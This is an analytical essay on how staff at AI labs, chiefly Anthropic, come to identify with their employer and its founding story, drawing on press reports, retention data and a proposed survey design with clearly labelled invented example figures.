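Suppose an engineer named Nora joins a breakaway lab five years after its founding. In her first week, a founder tells the new hires that he left a larger lab because its chief executive lied to him about safety. A year later, Nora tells a friend that her lab has to build AGI.

Nora, a new employee, accepts a first-hand account that a few people at another AI lab "could not be trusted". Over the next months she sees colleagues delay a release to run more tests, and decides that "we are different". But she hasn't seen how the other lab tests its models, so she is comparing what she knows of her own lab with a five-year-old account of its competitor. She now says "we" without thinking about it, and feels mildly insulted when a colleague remarks that the other lab has improved.

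"We must build" doesn't follow from the founder's account. Nora could believe all of it and still decide that governments should restrain the larger lab, or that she should work for an outside evaluator. To conclude that her lab must build AGI, she also has to believe that someone will build it anyway and that one more lab makes the outcome safer. She may have heard all of this in the same talk and trusted it equally, although the founder had firsthand knowledge only of the lie.

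In Nora's second year, the lab weakens a safety promise. She may accept the explanation that competitors forced the change, which her distrust of the larger lab makes more persuasive. Or she may decide that her own leaders have become what they once condemned. If several colleagues agree with her and nobody in charge will listen, they may start to talk about leaving together.

| Link in Nora's case | Best support | Main weakness |
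|---|---|---|
| The founders feel betrayed and unheard, and leave | Correlational, with case studies; experiments on where groups divide | Surveys measured intentions |
| People who already agree join them | Correlational, from churches | Employees also choose jobs for pay and interest |
| The lab keeps telling the story | Case studies | Clark chose successful colleges |
| The story makes her identify with the lab | Correlational | Rivalry had no clear effect among alumni |
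| She stays and does extra work | Correlational, from a meta-analysis | Pay or good managers could explain both |
| She excuses misconduct that helps the lab | Correlational | Found only with a strong belief in returning favors |
| She resents praise of the competitor | Experimental | Participants were judging political camps |
| She concludes that the lab must build AGI | None from these studies | Needs beliefs the story doesn't establish |
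| She decides that her leaders are hypocrites | Case study | One advertising agency |

Nora may also have believed before she applied that her lab must build AGI, in which case the founder's talk only confirmed her belief. A lab could check whether employees arrive with such beliefs by asking applicants what they believe and asking again a year after they start. It could also tell the founding story to some new hires in their first week, chosen at random, and give the rest only technical training. The second group would still hear the story from colleagues, so the experiment would probably understate the story's effect.

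## What is known about employees of the AI labs

No published study appears to have measured how strongly employees of any AI lab identify with their employer. The closest is probably *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of people who work on AI in universities and companies. Its 67 respondents at Google DeepMind were slightly less negative about their workplace than other respondents, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The survey gave separate scores only for DeepMind, Google and Apple. These scores are also an imperfect measure of identification, because people can like their workplace without taking criticism of it personally.

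The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from interviews, farewell letters, hiring figures and one threat of mass resignation. Most of it concerns Anthropic. Reporters examined the company's culture closely in the year it went public.

### What Anthropic's staff hear

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei talks to the whole company twice a month for about an hour, using a three- or four-page document that covers subjects from products to geopolitics. Employees call these meetings "Dario Vision Quests". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* that he wants staff to believe that "everyone else there is working for the right reason". In contrast, Amodei said, people at other AI companies work against one another, though he didn't name the companies.

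In August 2026 The Information published *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, based on interviews with Anthropic's investors, employees and former employees. In Z Finance's translation, a person who often talked with the co-founders in the early days says that opposition to OpenAI, and above all to Altman, united them. The source says they seriously believed Altman would bring about the end of the world, and calls this a very productive rallying cry. According to the article, Amodei still worries that Altman will end up controlling the most powerful AI, and some employees joke that Amodei has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's username.

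The joke shows that employees who took no part in the quarrel know about it, and it suggests that some of them find their chief executive's view of Altman a little excessive.

Others at Anthropic have compared OpenAI to the tobacco industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. The leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" went to employees too, and Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, saw "clear, abject disdain" for Altman in it. Heath found only two leaked examples of Amodei's long messages to staff. People are more likely to leak an angry memo than a dull one, so his usual messages may mention Altman much less.

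*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several former employees explained the split much as the founders do. Some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also contributed, which the founders tend to leave out. But these employees spoke after a year of press coverage and may have learned some of this from it.

Less is known about what new employees are told at the other three labs. OpenAI's 2019 plan required employees to agree in writing that its Charter came before their financial returns, so their paperwork included part of the founding story. Applicants to Safe Superintelligence had probably read its mission statement, because its website contained little else. At xAI, the former employee who found all the labs' work identical and boring evidently hadn't come to see xAI as special.

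### How Anthropic chooses its employees

Anthropic tries to find out what applicants believe before it hires them. According to Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026), every candidate has a culture interview with an employee. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. The company's careers page uses the word "mission" six times in its overview of the hiring process.

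Applicants for administrative and policy jobs, not just research jobs, have these interviews, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. One applicant had to read Amodei's essays on AI's possible good and bad futures beforehand. Another source said that after a candidate was rejected, a recruiter compared the interview to a test of whether the candidate was willing to join the "cult".

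A company that hires this way would have unusually like-minded employees even if nobody changed their mind after joining. But the interviews may partly select for skill at interviewing. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and the question about worthless stock has circulated on Blind, an anonymous site for workers. One user wrote that they had told an interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Applicants who read that post would know to answer differently.

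Amodei seems unsure that the filter works. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* repeats a report that he used that phrase in private about people who had left. The remark is secondhand, but the worry is plausible, because most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, while many of the thousands who joined later were applying to one of the most valuable companies in the world.

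### Why people say they joined

Founders of breakaway labs talk a lot about their distrust of a rival. Employees who explain why they joined also talk about their trust in a particular person and where they can be useful.

Joe Carlsmith had led research on AI's likely impact at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out Claude's character and values. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, arguing that he might do the most good from inside a leading lab. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thought that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thought it possible that Anthropic should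 someday drop out of the race, even if no other lab did.

Carlsmith let Anthropic's communications staff see the post before he published it. That would usually be a reason to discount it, but a press office is unlikely to have added those opinions. His case shows that a person can take a job at a frontier lab while rejecting much of the founders' argument for building AGI.

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic for more personal reasons. In 2022 he had offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and was leaning toward a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. Then an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) writes that in retrospect this was when he decided to join. He trusted a well-connected man he had just met, and distrust of OpenAI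 doesn't seem to have influenced his decision. He also expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its AI for good. He wrote this account four years later, mostly from memory, and warns readers not to take it as a description of the company.

Boris Cherny, a lead engineer, told the columnist behind Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* that any employee, if asked in private, will say they came to make AI safe. Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about AI wiping out humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The teammate's reply shows that such claims aren't true of every employee, and the awkward pause may explain why people still make them.

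### Whether shares change what people believe

Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares but acknowledged the conflict of interest, since his work could affect decisions that cost the company money. He wanted to give money away, but he also wanted security, freedom in his career and the means to help his family. He planned to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

Commenters on Carlsmith's post disagreed about how much this matters. One Anthropic employee wrote that the value of the shares had almost no effect on his or her judgment compared with other pressures, such as a social circle made up of colleagues, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know. Another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence of being unaffected by it. Both could be right, but the other pressures the employee listed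 would still be sources of bias if Anthropic paid everyone only in cash.

Shares can also tie employees to a company even if they don't want to be rich. When Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. The employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said that Anthropic matches such gifts three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half their shares. An employee who wants to fund malaria nets therefore has a strong interest in the company's success, perhaps stronger than that of a colleague saving for a house.

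### Why people say they left

| Person | Departure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan Vendrov | Anthropic, 2023 | The work didn't seem to serve the mission |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety had fallen behind products |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what mattered most |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly |

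Leike's criticism is closest to Anthropic's founding story, since he accused OpenAI of the same neglect. Sharma had led Anthropic's research on safeguards. In a farewell statement quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He saw this in himself, the company and society. He doesn't accuse anyone of a particular act in the published passage.

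Coxon went furthest. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to The State of AI, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. He concluded that the difference between the two companies was too small to matter. But he is only one researcher, and he probably didn't see everything that either company did about safety.

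These people probably aren't typical of those who leave. Someone who moves to a competitor for more money has little reason to publish a letter about it, so public farewells make conscience look like a more common motive than it is. People who resign do give something up, which makes their stated reasons more believable than a complaint from someone who stays. Vendrov gave up his unvested shares. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* reports that he hadn't thought about them until a friend brought them up.

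His memoir is also the best description of how doubt feels inside a lab. Within weeks he suspected that Anthropic was choosing dull commercial work to pay for bigger models, and he couldn't see how its safety research would scale. But his colleagues were brilliant and their arguments persuasive. "I can't win any of the arguments," he remembers thinking, so he looked for better arguments and worked harder. A survey that winter might have counted him as a supporter of the company's strategy, though nobody had convinced him and he had only stopped trusting his own objections.

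According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a former employee quoted by *The Washington Post* said that many colleagues think they are building AI for all humanity, and therefore find it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. This account came closest to describing how belief in the mission could lead employees to believe in the company's right to build AI. But it is one person's view of what colleagues think, and it doesn't show whether they thought so before they joined.

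### The letter of November 2023

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign in November 2023 unless the board brought Altman back. No other action by a lab's staff has been nearly as large. At first glance, the threat looks like overwhelming evidence of loyalty.

A signature on the letter is weak evidence of what the signer thought of Altman. Sutskever had argued for Altman's removal and signed to try to save the company. Other employees may have signed because they admired Altman or simply because they thought the board had behaved badly, and there is no way to tell which from the letter.

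Another possible explanation is financial, since even employees who disliked Altman had good reason to want him back if they owned shares and the company might collapse without him. But this can't account for everyone, because recent recruits would have earned few shares.

Colleagues' decisions also influenced who signed. Once most of a team has said it will leave, anyone who stays can expect few coworkers and a project that may not survive. Each new signature made the threat more believable and the people who hadn't signed easier to notice. The first hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than the last hundred, and a list of names doesn't show who hesitated.

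The signers threatened to leave OpenAI, although people devoted mainly to the organization might be expected to stay and defend it under a new chief executive. They may have felt that OpenAI consisted of its people, so leaving together would preserve what they valued. Or they may have expected the threat to work without their having to carry it out. It did work, so nobody found out how many would have left.

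### Who stays

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published the most widely quoted figures on staff retention in May 2025. It took people who had joined each company between 2021 and early 2023 and worked out how many were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
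| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is only two percentage points, which would be two people if SignalFire's Anthropic group had 100. The lab was small at the time, and Vendrov remembers about forty people in the office when he started. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without a recent break with a rival to tell recruits about, so a lab doesn't need a founding story based on distrust to keep its staff.

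The larger gap with OpenAI needs more explanation. For many people in OpenAI's group, those two years included the board crisis and the departures that followed. Those who left may have been tired of the turmoil, whatever they thought of the mission.

Anthropic employees' shares also became far more valuable. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in 2023 and $61.5 billion in March 2025. That year, people who had worked there for at least two years could sell the company up to a fifth of their shares, for at most $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The offer probably came too late to influence most of the people SignalFire counted, but they could already see the valuation rising.

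A more recent figure looks even better for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the company's IPO filing gave "regrettable attrition" of 1 percent over the year to September 2026, and that Anthropic credited its culture. The company decides which departures it regrets, so the figure isn't comparable with other labs' ordinary turnover figures. The period also came just before the largest share sale in history, which gave even employees who had stopped believing in the mission a strong financial reason to stay until November.

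Refusing a large offer from elsewhere would be better evidence of commitment. When Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay in 2025, Amodei said that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy something money couldn't buy. But he had an incentive to say so, and his employees had a financial reason to stay because they already owned shares in a fast-growing company. At least two did go to Meta, where both had previously worked for years, according to Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

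Anthropic's seven founders still control the company together, while all eleven of Musk's co-founders have left xAI and one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders has gone to Meta. More than half of Anthropic's founders had at some point lived in the same group house, so friendship may have kept them together as much as the mission has. The Amodeis' stakes were worth more than $21 billion each after the IPO, though they have pledged 80 percent of them to charity. Valuable shares don't always keep founders together, however. xAI's co-founders left a company that was about to go public as part of SpaceX, and The Information reported in May 2026 that more than 50 other people had recently left.

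### Who changes sides

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the other way round. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. The people who know the labs best seem to prefer Anthropic.

Company size may explain part of the ratio. If the ratio compares the number of moves, a larger company will lose more people to a smaller one than it gains from it, even when nobody prefers either. Suppose OpenAI had four times as many engineers, and every engineer at both labs had the same chance of switching. Four people would then move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. That would leave a twofold difference, part of which may be because Anthropic was growing quickly and had many jobs to fill. SignalFire's researchers expected some movement toward a popular startup, but found the scale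 striking.

Another possible explanation is that engineers want to work on whichever model is best at the moment. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the pattern is probably cyclical for this reason. Claude was already very popular with programmers in 2025. If Shamos is right, the flow of engineers should reverse once a competitor has led for long enough, which would not be expected if the founding story is what attracts them.

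Some people have moved the other way. NDTV's Hindi site reported that Dylan Scandinaro left his safety work at Anthropic in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. Someone who distrusted OpenAI could still make that move, since a careful person may do more good at a careless lab, but it would be a strange choice for someone who thought of OpenAI as a tobacco company. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in 2026 and moved to Meta that August. Moves like his suggest that many researchers see the labs as employers with different projects and pay.

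The labs' leaders are more hostile to each other. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister and the technology executives joined hands for the cameras. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, touched elbows instead, according to To Vima.

Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers were probably a small and unusually worried minority, but they supported a ban that would apply to their own employers as well as to rival labs. Carlsmith had not signed when a commenter asked him about it, because he wanted to think through the condition about public support.

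Some researchers also distrust Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." He didn't say why. Some may believe that Anthropic is careless, while others may only think that it is ahead and could still consider it the most careful of the leading labs.

### A study that could separate selection from belief change

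To show that a lab had changed its recruits' beliefs, a study would need to survey them before they start and again a year later. It would also need to survey people who turned down an offer, because everyone's opinions about AI can change in a year.

Outside researchers would have to start surveying applicants before the first interview, because applicants may read the chief executive's essays to prepare. The survey would ask how much they trust this lab and its rivals, whether they think someone will build AGI anyway, and whether they think this lab should. A year later, the researchers would ask everyone who had received an offer the same questions. They would also ask those who had joined the standard questions about how strongly they identify with the lab.

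Suppose applicants rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that the world would be safer if this lab built AGI first. These figures are invented:

| Group | Before the interview | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Declined | 50 | 54 | +4 |

After a year the groups are 26 points apart. Twenty of those points were there before anyone started work, so they reflect selection, and working at the lab accounts for at most the other 6. A survey of current staff and outsiders would find only the 26-point gap, and a reader might attribute all of it to the lab's culture.

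If individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Anthropic grew from a little over 800 employees to about 5,300 between early 2025 and late 2026, so it could supply enough new hires. People who declined an offer may be harder to find. Those who declined over pay or family would be the most useful, since their beliefs are probably closest to those of the people who accepted. Some people should have declined over pay, because Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers.

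The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who quit. If five of ten recruits rate the lab at 90 and the other five rate it at 50, the average is 70. If three of those who rated it at 50 leave during the year, the average among the remaining seven rises to about 79, although nobody has changed their mind.

Shares would be harder to account for, because only people who join receive them. The researchers could check whether recruits with larger grants changed their opinions more. They could also compare people who, like Vendrov, had offers from two labs, grouping them by the lab they chose. Both groups would own shares and hear a founding story. If each group came to trust its own lab more and the other lab less, facts about the labs would not explain the change well, because both groups had access to the same facts.
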